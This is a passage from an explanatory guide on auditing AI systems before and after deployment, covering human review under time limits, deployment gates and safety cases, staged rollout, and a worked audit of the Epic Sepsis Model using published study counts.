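A reviewer who catches errors in an unhurried test may not have time to catch them at work. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to draft 400 decisions a day, and a caseworker needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 20 hours. If a caseworker can spend six hours a day on reviews, the office needs four people. If it assigns only one, she has 54 seconds per decision, and the office should test how well she and the AI do together under that time limit.

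She could instead spend three minutes on each of 120 randomly chosen decisions. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, there are eight errors a day, and her sample will contain two or three of them. If she catches 35%, as the nurses did in the invented test, she will correct fewer than one a day.

A better plan is to divide the work by stakes. If 60 of the 400 drafts would stop somebody's payments, she can spend three hours checking all of those before they take effect, and the remaining three hours checking a random sample of 60 others. She shouldn't sample only the drafts the AI is least confident about, because she would miss its confident errors.

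### Conditions for real review, and signs of a formality

The law may require a person to oversee the system, but appointing one doesn't make the oversight work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collected examples of failed oversight in EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Reviewers need competence, time, information and authority, and auditors can look for evidence of each:

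| Condition | Evidence before launch | Sign after launch that review is a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Staff correct wrong outputs in the joint test | Reviewers can't describe an error the system tends to make |
| Time | They do so within the time the rota allows | They approve cases faster than anyone could read them |
| Information | They can open the original records as well as the AI's summary | They hardly ever open the records |
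| Authority | They can overrule the system without a manager's permission | Overrides have almost stopped, or only overrides need a written reason |

Authority is the easiest of these to grant on paper and withhold in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that got different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on benefits, staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

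Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending who worked with either a fairer AI system or a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If a caseworker can approve a draft with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, the office should expect her to let more errors through.

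A high rate of agreement between staff and an AI system is a warning sign that staff may be deferring to it, but the system may also be usually right. An external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. To interpret that figure, auditors need to know how often officers would have reached the same conclusion without seeing the recommendation. A joint test measures this in the arm where staff work without AI. If staff agree with the system in 80% of cases when they can't see its output and in 95% when they can, it is changing their minds in many of the other 20%, and the auditors should check whether it does so when it is wrong.

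After launch, managers can keep testing reviewers with planted cases. Airport security, for example, occasionally inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and tells the screener at once whether she caught them. In a benefits office, the software has to remove planted cases before they affect a real claimant. The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as autonomous wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

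### What a test costs, and when a smaller one will do

Most hospitals can spare the staff time for the test with twelve nurses. If each case takes four minutes, the 360 judgements take 24 hours of nursing time, and half an hour of practice per nurse adds six. If two experts each spend 20 minutes preparing every case, that adds another 20 hours. The total is about 50 hours, plus the analysis. Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that their tests need a lot of planning and expertise, and are slow and expensive compared with automated tests of the AI alone. They are developing software and a guide to simpler analysis to make such tests easier.

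A smaller test can expose a serious flaw. The hospital could show five nurses the same convincing error, one nurse at a time. If at least half of all nurses would miss the error, the chance that all five catch it is at most 1 in 32. A team can run this test in an afternoon with a mock-up of the screen, before anyone has built the tool. If all five nurses catch the error, that is a reason to continue, but it doesn't prove the tool is safe, because up to 45% of nurses could still miss the error (the 95% upper bound).

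For low-stakes work, the small test may be enough. A clerk who checks the forecast of sensor orders against the stockroom will notice most mistakes, and the hospital can correct them the following week. For a safety-critical decision, the hospital should run the larger test and repeat it whenever the provider changes the model or the screen. If it can't, it should not list the reviewer as a safeguard, and it should judge the plan as though nobody would catch the AI's errors.

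## Deciding whether to deploy, and on what conditions

Once the auditors know which decisions are safety-critical, what consequences errors would have, how good the data are and how staff perform with the tool, an accountable person has to decide what to do with each planned function.

### Five outcomes

The deployer can choose one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Findings that lead to it | A function in the hospital's plan |
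|---|---|---|
| Automate | Errors do little harm or an independent safeguard stops them, and the system alone does at least as well as present practice | Ordering finger sensors |
| Augment | A person has to decide, and a joint test shows that staff do better with the AI and still catch its worst errors | Showing the past hour's oxygen readings beside each alarm |
| Restrict to certain cases | The evidence is good for some cases only, and the deployer can reliably keep the others out | Ranking alarms for adults on the two tested models of monitor |
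| Postpone | A specific gap stands in the way, and the deployer can close it | Suggesting alarm limits, until a test shows that nurses correct bad ones |
| Do not deploy | No available repair would make the risk acceptable, or a simpler change would work as well | Muting oxygen alarms |

A restriction protects patients only if something enforces it. For example, the software can refuse to rank alarms from an untested monitor. A memo telling nurses to ignore the list for certain patients is not enough, because they are likely to forget it on a busy night. If the deployer postpones a function, it should record what is missing, who will supply it and by what date. If nobody can say what finding would justify deploying the function, the deployer should reject it instead of leaving it on a list of pending projects, since it may then go into use unnoticed during a software update.

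An organisation can restrict an AI agent by limiting its permissions. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in companies, widens these permissions over five levels, much as the AAM/5C model does. At level 0, the agent runs only in a sandbox. At level 1, it can retrieve and summarise approved information, and at level 2, it prepares actions for a person to approve. *CAGE-1* advises most companies to begin at levels 1 and 2.

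### Weighted scores and gates

The simplest way to combine findings is a weighted score. The team rates the plan on each criterion, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the weights show the organisation's priorities. A department with thirty proposals can also use the totals to decide which to examine first. But a good result on one criterion can cancel out a disqualifying result on another, so a tool that saved enough nursing time could score well despite missing emergencies.

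A gate is a minimum condition that a plan must meet, so high scores on other criteria can't make up for failing it. But the cutoff is more precise than the evidence. If the maximum allowed score is 0.70, a plan that scores 0.69 passes and one that scores 0.71 fails, though nobody can measure such things to two decimal places. A plan can also barely pass every gate and still be poor overall.

### The five-gate protocol

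Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, combine the two methods. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, and their protocol is for deciding whether to automate a role that people now perform. The organisation takes five gates in order and stops at the first failure:

| Gate | What it measures | Passes at | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Saving as a share of the present cost | 15% or more | Preserve |
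| 2. Tacit knowledge erosion (TKE) | Loss of judgement that nobody can fully write down | Under 0.70 | Preserve |
| 3. Resilience reduction (RR) | Loss of people who could step in when automated systems fail | Under 0.70 | Preserve |
| 4. Regulatory exposure (RE) | Conflict with present or future rules on human oversight | Under 0.70 | Hybrid |
| 5. Socio-institutional capital degradation (SCD) | Loss of trust among customers and staff | Under 0.70 | Augment |
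| Composite check | Weighted average of the four risk scores | Under 0.60 | Hybrid |

"Preserve" means a person keeps the role. In a hybrid, the AI acts and a person supervises. The organisation automates a role only if it passes all five gates and the composite check.

Each risk score is a weighted sum of three components, which the protocol rescales to run from 0 to 1:

TKE = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

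RR = 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation

RE = 0.4 × consequentiality + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × reversal cost

SCD = 0.35 × relationships + 0.35 × legitimacy + 0.30 × labour

Composite = 0.30 × TKE + 0.25 × RR + 0.30 × RE + 0.15 × SCD

One of the paper's examples is a role approving loans in the United Kingdom. Its consequentiality score combines direct effects on customers (0.8), involvement in credit decisions (1.0) and handling of sensitive data (0.6). The weighted sum is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, the highest possible value, so it becomes 1.00 after rescaling.

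For jurisdiction, three bodies audit the role (1.0), regulation requires a human in the loop (1.0) and regulators have imposed sanctions in similar cases (0.8). The protocol multiplies the weighted sum by a country factor, which is 1.1 for the UK:

(0.3 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8) × 1.1 = 1.034

Possible values run from 0.048 to 1.128, so 1.034 rescales to 0.913. Bringing human oversight back later would cost €200,000, which counts as 0.40 because the scale tops out at €500,000. The score is therefore

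RE = 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.913 + 0.2 × 0.40 ≈ 0.85.

This score is above 0.70, so a role that has passed the first three gates becomes a hybrid. Removing only the legal requirement would lower the score to 0.68, and the role would pass.

The value of the gates is easiest to see in a lopsided case. Take a role with a TKE of 0.95 and scores of 0.20 on the other three risks. Its composite is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.425,

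well under 0.60. An organisation that looked only at the average would automate the role and lose knowledge it could hardly rebuild, but gate 2 stops it. The composite check catches the opposite pattern. A role that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate, yet its average is also 0.65, so it becomes a hybrid.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes another compromise between scores and gates. He rates an agent's readiness from 0 to 100 on tested behaviour, context (its instructions, data and tools), compliance and governance, then takes the geometric mean, which a low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 5, 80, 80 and 80 have an ordinary average of about 61 and a geometric mean of 40. But scores of 40, 90, 90 and 90 still give 73, so he adds "hard blocks", such as a critical safety failure, that cap the total below the level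 needed for release. Missing evidence also blocks release. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the tool that calculates the index. To validate the index, he examines whether low scores predict failures in that tool's own tests, which is weaker evidence than predicting failures at work.

### Where the protocol falls short

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their protocol. They set the weights and thresholds by consensus inside the lab in early 2026, for financial services, and tried them on stylised roles. A comparison with the outcomes of past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. Two analysts could also disagree on questions such as how much expert judgement a role requires, and nobody has measured how often they would. They report that the paper's four main examples keep their outcomes if the deciding threshold rises by 14%, but this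 shows only that the invented roles aren't close to the threshold.

The formulas also still average factors within each gate, because each risk score is a weighted sum. For example, a role deciding insurance claims in Spain, where the country factor is 1.2, might affect customers, handle sensitive data, be audited by one body, have no past sanctions, and cost €200,000 to reverse. It would score about 0.49 and pass gate 4 even if regulation required a human in the loop. A legal requirement should therefore be a separate gate.

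The order of the gates can also give a role with more problems less human control. A role that fails only the trust gate is classified as augmentation, so a person decides. If it also fails the regulatory gate, the protocol stops at that gate and classifies the role as a hybrid, in which the AI acts. One input to the resilience score also looks reversed. A role whose staff detect new kinds of threat gets a lower risk score than one whose staff don't, even though replacing those staff would lose more.

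The biggest omission for a deployer is that none of the 29 fields behind the gates records how often the AI system errs or how good its data are, so a good tool and a bad one at the same price would get the same result. A hospital would do better to borrow the structure and write its own gates. It might require that every input arrives before the decision, that the law permits the use, that an upper bound on the miss rate is below an agreed limit, and that staff catch the worst errors in a joint test.

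If the limit on the miss rate is 5%, a tool that misses 2 of 100 real cases would fail that gate, because the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 6.3%. The hospital should still check every other gate after one failure, so it knows everything it would have to repair.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Its writers break that claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, and they state the assumptions the argument depends on. Industries such as nuclear power and air traffic control have long required safety cases.

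For the ranked list of alarms, the main claim might be that the list won't delay the response to a dangerous fall in oxygen. This depends on three smaller claims: the monitors still sound regardless of what the list shows, nurses keep responding to the sounds, and the list rarely puts a dangerous alarm near the bottom. The hospital can support the first claim by disconnecting the tool and triggering an alarm, and the third with a silent trial. It has no evidence for the second, because nurses have never worked with the list. Setting out the claims this way exposes the missing evidence, which a safety score of four out of five might hide.

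A team at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building such arguments for components that use machine learning. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages with the example of a car that recognises road signs:

1. **Scope.** The team defines the system, its surroundings and the hazards, such as driving past a stop sign.
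2. **Requirements.** It turns each hazard into something measurable, for instance a limit on missed signs.
3. **Data.** It justifies the data for training and testing.
4. **Learning.** It records why it chose this model and this way of training it.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on difficult cases that played no part in development, such as half-hidden signs in fog, and finds how much fog the model can tolerate.
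6. **Deployment.** It repeats tests on the car's own computer, where a lighter version of the software may perform worse, and plans how to monitor the model in use.

The team writes the argument alongside the development work and may have to return to an earlier stage if a test fails. A hospital that buys its tool can do the first two stages and the last itself, but it needs the provider's evidence for the other three.

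AMLAS takes a lot of work. It produces 34 separate pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's emergency braking system. It also suits models that learn from labelled examples better than large language models, because Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for the former. The open questions they list include how to set precise safety metrics and how to keep the evidence valid during use.

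It is also uncertain whether safety cases make health care safer. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews the practice in other industries and calls for research on its effectiveness and cost. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines a programme that tried safety cases in health care. People involved saw potential value in them, but senior leaders faced a dilemma over whether to fix predicted risks first or problems that had already harmed patients. A well-written safety case can also persuade readers of something false, so one person should have the job of looking for flaws in it.

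It makes sense for most deployers to use pass/fail gates for conditions that nobody should trade away, and a short written argument for each safety-critical function. A two-page argument with its weakest claim identified is more useful than a long one that nobody on the ward has read. Weighted scores can help decide which of the remaining proposals to pursue first.

### The written decision

The audit should end in a short record that someone who missed every meeting could act on. For the ranked list, it might contain:

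| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restrict: adult patients, two models of monitor, day shifts for the first eight weeks |
| Evidence | Results of the silent trial and the joint test, with the tool's version number |
| Unresolved doubts | Nurses may respond more slowly to the monitors once they trust the list |
| Owner | The unit's senior nurse, by name, with authority to switch the tool off |
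| Conditions | Monitors keep sounding; the provider announces changes 30 days ahead; an expert reviews ten low-ranked alarms a week |
| Fallback | Staff close the list and work from the monitors, and practise this every month |
| Stopping rule | Switch off after one serious injury linked to the ranking, or after four dangerous alarms ranked too low in a month |

Each doubt needs a measurement that could settle it. In this case, the hospital can compare response times before and after launch. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, complains that many organisations report figures on dashboards without connecting them to any decision about the system. The hospital can avoid this by writing beside each figure what action it will take in response.

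The fallback has to cover a sudden loss of the system as well as a bad output. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* recounts how the Argentine financial start-up Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. The company's only recourse was an online form. A benefits office that has reassigned the caseworkers who used to draft decisions by hand could not fall back on manual drafting after such a loss, even if its plan called for it.

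A stopping rule should detect a real rise in errors but seldom be triggered by chance. Suppose the hospital expects one dangerous alarm a month to be ranked too low, which it can tolerate because the monitors still sound, and decides to stop the system if there are four or more such errors in a month. If the errors occur independently, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 2% of months, or roughly once in four and a half years. If the true rate triples, the rule has a 35% chance of triggering in any month, so it would take almost three months on average. Adding a second rule, such as seven errors in any three months, would shorten the wait but cause more false stops. The team should agree on the numbers before launch, because people may be reluctant to stop a project once it seems successful.

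The record also needs to include the inputs, any scores and the version of the method for later review. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues use language models to break a process into tasks and draft explanations, but not to calculate scores, so that the same inputs always give the same decision. This does not improve the quality of the inputs.

### Readiness checks for agents

An agent needs extra checks because it can handle the same task differently each time. The checklist from Huo and colleagues includes recording trajectories and testing whole workflows. It also has domain experts and the agent's developers review a sample of trajectories before launch to find out how the agent typically fails in this line of work. They then set acceptance criteria for correctness, safety and compliance, and decide how to reverse the agent's actions. After launch, they set alerts for unusual sequences of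 tool calls and match users' complaints with the relevant trajectories.

The acceptance criteria have to apply to repeated runs. An agent that mishandles a certain loan application one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test on it. The bank needs about 30 faultless runs of the same application to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, and those runs don't measure how the agent handles other applications. The bank might therefore run its ten most dangerous scenarios 30 times each and a few hundred ordinary ones once.

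No checklist can establish that this is enough, because there is no widely accepted measure of how much testing an agent needs. Huo and colleagues also cite a study of open-source projects in which only 7–8% of tests for agents covered matters such as security, performance and resilience. Auditors should therefore ask for a demonstration of each item ticked. If the team ticks "we have a rollback procedure", it can let the agent work for a day in a copy of the bank's systems and then try to restore every record. It will probably find that some actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, cannot be undone, and those should require approval first.

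### What only use reveals, and how to start

Some critics doubt how much checks before launch can achieve. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment. Jia, Verrill and colleagues write in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* that regulatory approval gives confidence in how a company developed a system, but new hazards can arise from how a hospital fits the system into its work. Paterson and colleagues report that deployment of the same prostate cancer system revealed a hazard its designers had not identified. The AI correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on its map. This discovery prompted a re-examination of the original hazard analysis.

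This is a good reason not to treat the first audit as final, but it doesn't justify skipping that audit. When a hospital discovers a system's dangers through use, patients are harmed, and they can't always recover. Problems are also harder to fix once a system is running, since, as Vadlamani and colleagues note, a team under time pressure may be unable to retrain the model. An audit that removes the foreseeable dangers lets the hospital learn about the others while few people are exposed and someone is watching closely.

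A deployer should introduce an AI system in stages. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026), a framework for teams that defend computer networks, has five: an offline benchmark, a replay of past incidents, a simulated attack, a silent trial and finally limited live use. The first four can expose many faults before anyone relies on the output.

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes how three specialist centres in England's National Health Service phased in an AI system for reading prostate biopsies. In the first of four phases, pathologists worked without the AI to provide a baseline. In the next two, a pilot and a full study, they completed and locked their own report before looking at the AI's output, and resolved any disagreement before authorising the diagnosis. The study covered 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with AI assistance.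 When the AI served as a second reader, its output led pathologists to change the diagnosis or cancer grade of 21 of 386 patients (5.4%). The paper's abstract describes 5 of those changes as potentially affecting treatment decisions.

The University of Oxford's headline for the results, *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), is a little too general. Even if none of the 386 patients had come to harm from the AI, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 0.8%. Patients were also protected by the locked report, which an ordinary hospital might drop to save time. The study is stronger evidence for introducing the software in this way, at centres like these, than for the software on its own.

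A staged deployment can give misleading early results if the first stage is too favourable. The first users are often volunteers with extra support, and they may check outputs more carefully than their colleagues will a year later. The hospital should therefore repeat its main measurements at each stage, and should measure the night shift before extending the tool to other units. To keep a trial from becoming permanent because nobody decided to stop it, the written decision should give each stage an end date, after which the hospital switches the tool off unless its owner has signed to approve the next stage.

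### What triggers a new audit

The evidence in an audit applies to one version of the system in one setting. Five kinds of change can make it out of date:

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the model behind the summaries | Performance on the test cases, and the joint test for safety-critical uses |
| Prompt | Someone adds "keep it short" to the instructions | Omissions, such as allergies |
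| Permission | An agent that drafted e-mails may now send them | The worst it could do with each tool and pair of tools |
| Population | The unit starts to admit children | Data for the new group, base rate and alert threshold |
| Workflow | Each nurse now has three patients instead of two | Safeguards, number of alerts and time for review |

An audit should cover small technical changes too, checking both the software and whether its users are trained to handle its errors. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites analyses which found that updated control software had gone into service without adequate review and that pilots lacked training in handling the related errors.

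Deployers don't need to repeat the whole audit every time they edit a prompt, and few could. They can keep a set of test cases with known answers, run it after each change, and repeat only the parts of the audit that the change affects. Running the same set every week also helps reveal changes that the provider hasn't announced. Staff should add new cases regularly, because a team that keeps adjusting a prompt until it passes the same 200 cases will eventually have one that works on those cases and few others. An agent that stores lessons from its own work is a harder problem because it can change without anyone editing it. The deployer should review and approve new lessons before the agent uses them, or turn the feature off.

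Gradual changes have no obvious starting point, so every decision also needs a review date. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues suggest quarterly reviews for automated roles and yearly reviews for those that people keep. They also project each risk score forward. In their example, a regulatory score of 0.62 rises by 0.05 a year, and they schedule a mandatory re-evaluation after three years, when it would be 0.77. But the score would cross the 0.70 limit after about 19 months. The protocol projects scores only to one, three and five years, so reviewers would have to notice the crossing at a quarterly review. Decisions against deployment also need review dates, since better data or a better model may remove the original objection.

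Even if each decision to automate a task is sound, together they can leave an organisation unable to work without AI. To detect this, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues calculate the share of a process's working time that falls in automated tasks, and issue a warning at 80%. If a bank automates all five equally long steps of handling a loan, the share is 100% and the warning appears. If regulation requires a person to supervise one of the five, the share is 80%, but the protocol cancels the warning. That exemption is too generous, because a supervisor who approves everything the system proposes may be no more able than anyone else to run the process when the system fails. The bank could test whether its staff can still do the work by asking them to handle a day's applications without the AI once a year.

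## A worked audit: a sepsis alert for a hospital

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an infection. It contributes to about 13 million deaths a year, according to the international treatment guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). Fast treatment saves lives, but early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, so hospitals have tried to detect it with software. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from each patient's record several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it adequately. Researchers have since published enough results to audit the model with real counts.

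Suppose that in 2021 a hospital with patients like those at the University of Michigan was considering the model and planned to alert staff whenever a patient's score reached 6 out of 100. Michigan's hospital used that threshold, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

### Decision points and stakes

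The plan looks like a single decision, but the map has at least four:

| Decision point | AI output | What else would stop an error | Safety-critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to examine a patient for sepsis now | An alert, or none | Routine observations and staff's own suspicion | Yes, because staff treat many cases late |
| Whether to start antibiotics | The same alert, on the doctor's screen | Examination and blood tests | Yes, if the doctor relies on the alert |
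| Where to set the threshold | The developer's recommended range | A review of missed cases, if anyone does one | Yes, because one setting affects every patient |
| Which old cases to use in staff training | A list of past high scores | A random sample of records | No |

Missing a case of sepsis can be fatal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A false alarm takes up staff time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

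### What the Michigan counts show

In June 2021 a University of Michigan team published an independent test of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 in its information sheet. The Michigan team found 0.63.

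Auditors can't tell from an AUC how many alerts staff would get, so they also need the counts. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. With a threshold of 6, they divide as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 843 (12%) of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. About 22 patients a day would have triggered an alert. If each assessment took 15 minutes (an invented figure), the assessments would have taken five and a half hours a day.

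The workload also depends on what counts as an alert. Healthcare Innovation reports two less favourable figures from the same study. If the model alerted staff only the first time a patient's score passed the threshold, staff would assess 15 patients for each one who eventually developed sepsis. If they reassessed patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within the next four hours, they would do 109 assessments per case. A provider could truthfully quote any of these figures, so auditors should ask which one matches the hospital's plan.

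### How many of those patients staff had already recognised

An alert helps only if staff haven't already acted. The Michigan team counted treatment as timely if the patient received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 patients the model flagged, 660 got timely antibiotics and 183 did not. The alerts can't have prompted the timely treatment, because the study excluded hospitalisations in which staff could have received alerts. Doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics for an infection without suspecting sepsis, so timely treatment is an imperfect but useful measure of whether they recognised it.

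Epic replied that in real use the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, "who otherwise might have been missed", as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The number is right, but auditors have to compare it with the total number of patients treated late. About 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 684 who didn't. Staff therefore treated about 867 patients late, and the model flagged 21% of them.

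The model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations. If the hospital had picked 18% of its patients at random, it would have expected to include about 157 of the 867. The model found only about 26 more. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* lists failure to compare an AI system with alternative solutions among the known faults of testing, and random selection is the simplest alternative.

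### What the developer's data measured

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained part of the gap between 0.76 and 0.63. Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Epic had therefore measured the model against sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. A member of the team says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently.

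The model's inputs also caused leakage. They included antibiotics, so a doctor's own prescription could trigger an alert. To measure how much the model gained from clinicians' suspicions, Kamran and colleagues tested it on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They counted the scores up to three different points:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were real |
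|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test of lactate, which often rises in sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal criteria. Judged only on its scores from before any such order, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of its alerts were correct, almost the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis.

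Removing antibiotics from the inputs would not have solved the whole problem. The team also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, when the team counted only scores from before treatment. Part of the difficulty is that a record holds little information before anyone suspects sepsis.

### The second version

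The new version Epic released in 2022 uses a different type of algorithm, and a hospital can train it on its own records. The new definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, requires organ function to worsen around the time of a suspected infection. To apply it to records, researchers treat an infection as suspected if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so an untreated patient with sepsis still doesn't count as a case. Dutta and colleagues list medication among the inputs, so an auditor should ask whether antibiotics are still included.

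*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The researchers set the thresholds so that each version caught 60% of cases. Dutta's team tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals.

| Where and when | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were real |
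|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The second version was better at all four sites, but most of its alerts were still false. At Michigan, it detected 60% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms on 17% of patients without sepsis, the same rate as in the 2021 study. But only 4.1% of patients in the new study had sepsis, compared with 6.6% in the old one, so the share of alerts that were correct rose only from 12% to 13%.

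The new version also appears to warn staff of cases they haven't yet recognised. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases the alert caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC fell to 0.75 on scores from before the first lactate test, still far better than chance.

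These studies report better results than a ward should expect, partly because Wong's team left out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the team excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If all of them count as misses, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%. That is probably too harsh, since staff may have recognised many of these patients on arrival.

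The second feature is the mix of patients. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, and many were easy to score as low risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. A hospital that wants an alert for its wards should ask for the AUC among admitted patients.

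The definition of sepsis also changes the results. Among the same 198,494 visits, Dutta's team found 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a definition for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one based on US quality reporting. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across these definitions. The hospital's clinicians should choose the definition before the test and check the labels by hand. Dutta's team reviewed 35 records, but a review of that size could find no errors even if about 8% of the labels were wrong.

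### What an alert should prompt

The hospital needs nurses, doctors and pharmacists who treat sepsis to decide what staff should do after an alert, because neither the developer nor the data team can. They could start from the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), which base the timing of antibiotics on how likely sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock. If sepsis is probable or the patient is in shock, antibiotics should start immediately, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and the patient isn't in shock, the guidelines suggest a rapid investigation, with antibiotics within three hours if concern persists. If infection is unlikely, they suggest holding off on antibiotics. Only about one alert in eight is correct, so an alert alone justifies examining the patient but not prescribing antibiotics.

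The experts also have to decide who gets the alert. Epic argued in 2021 that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards needed a higher one. This was a fair point, because a team whose job is to answer alerts can tolerate more false alarms than a nurse in the middle of a drug round.

Trials suggest that alerts can help when they are part of an organised response. Prescott and colleagues describe SCREEN, a randomised trial of 60,055 patients that combined electronic alerts with staff education and feedback. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower, though the trial can't show how much the alerts contributed. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two other trials. In one, with 598 emergency patients with sepsis, the hospital showed a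 warning flag in the record and notified a pharmacist, and the typical time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the other, in Thailand, an AI alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

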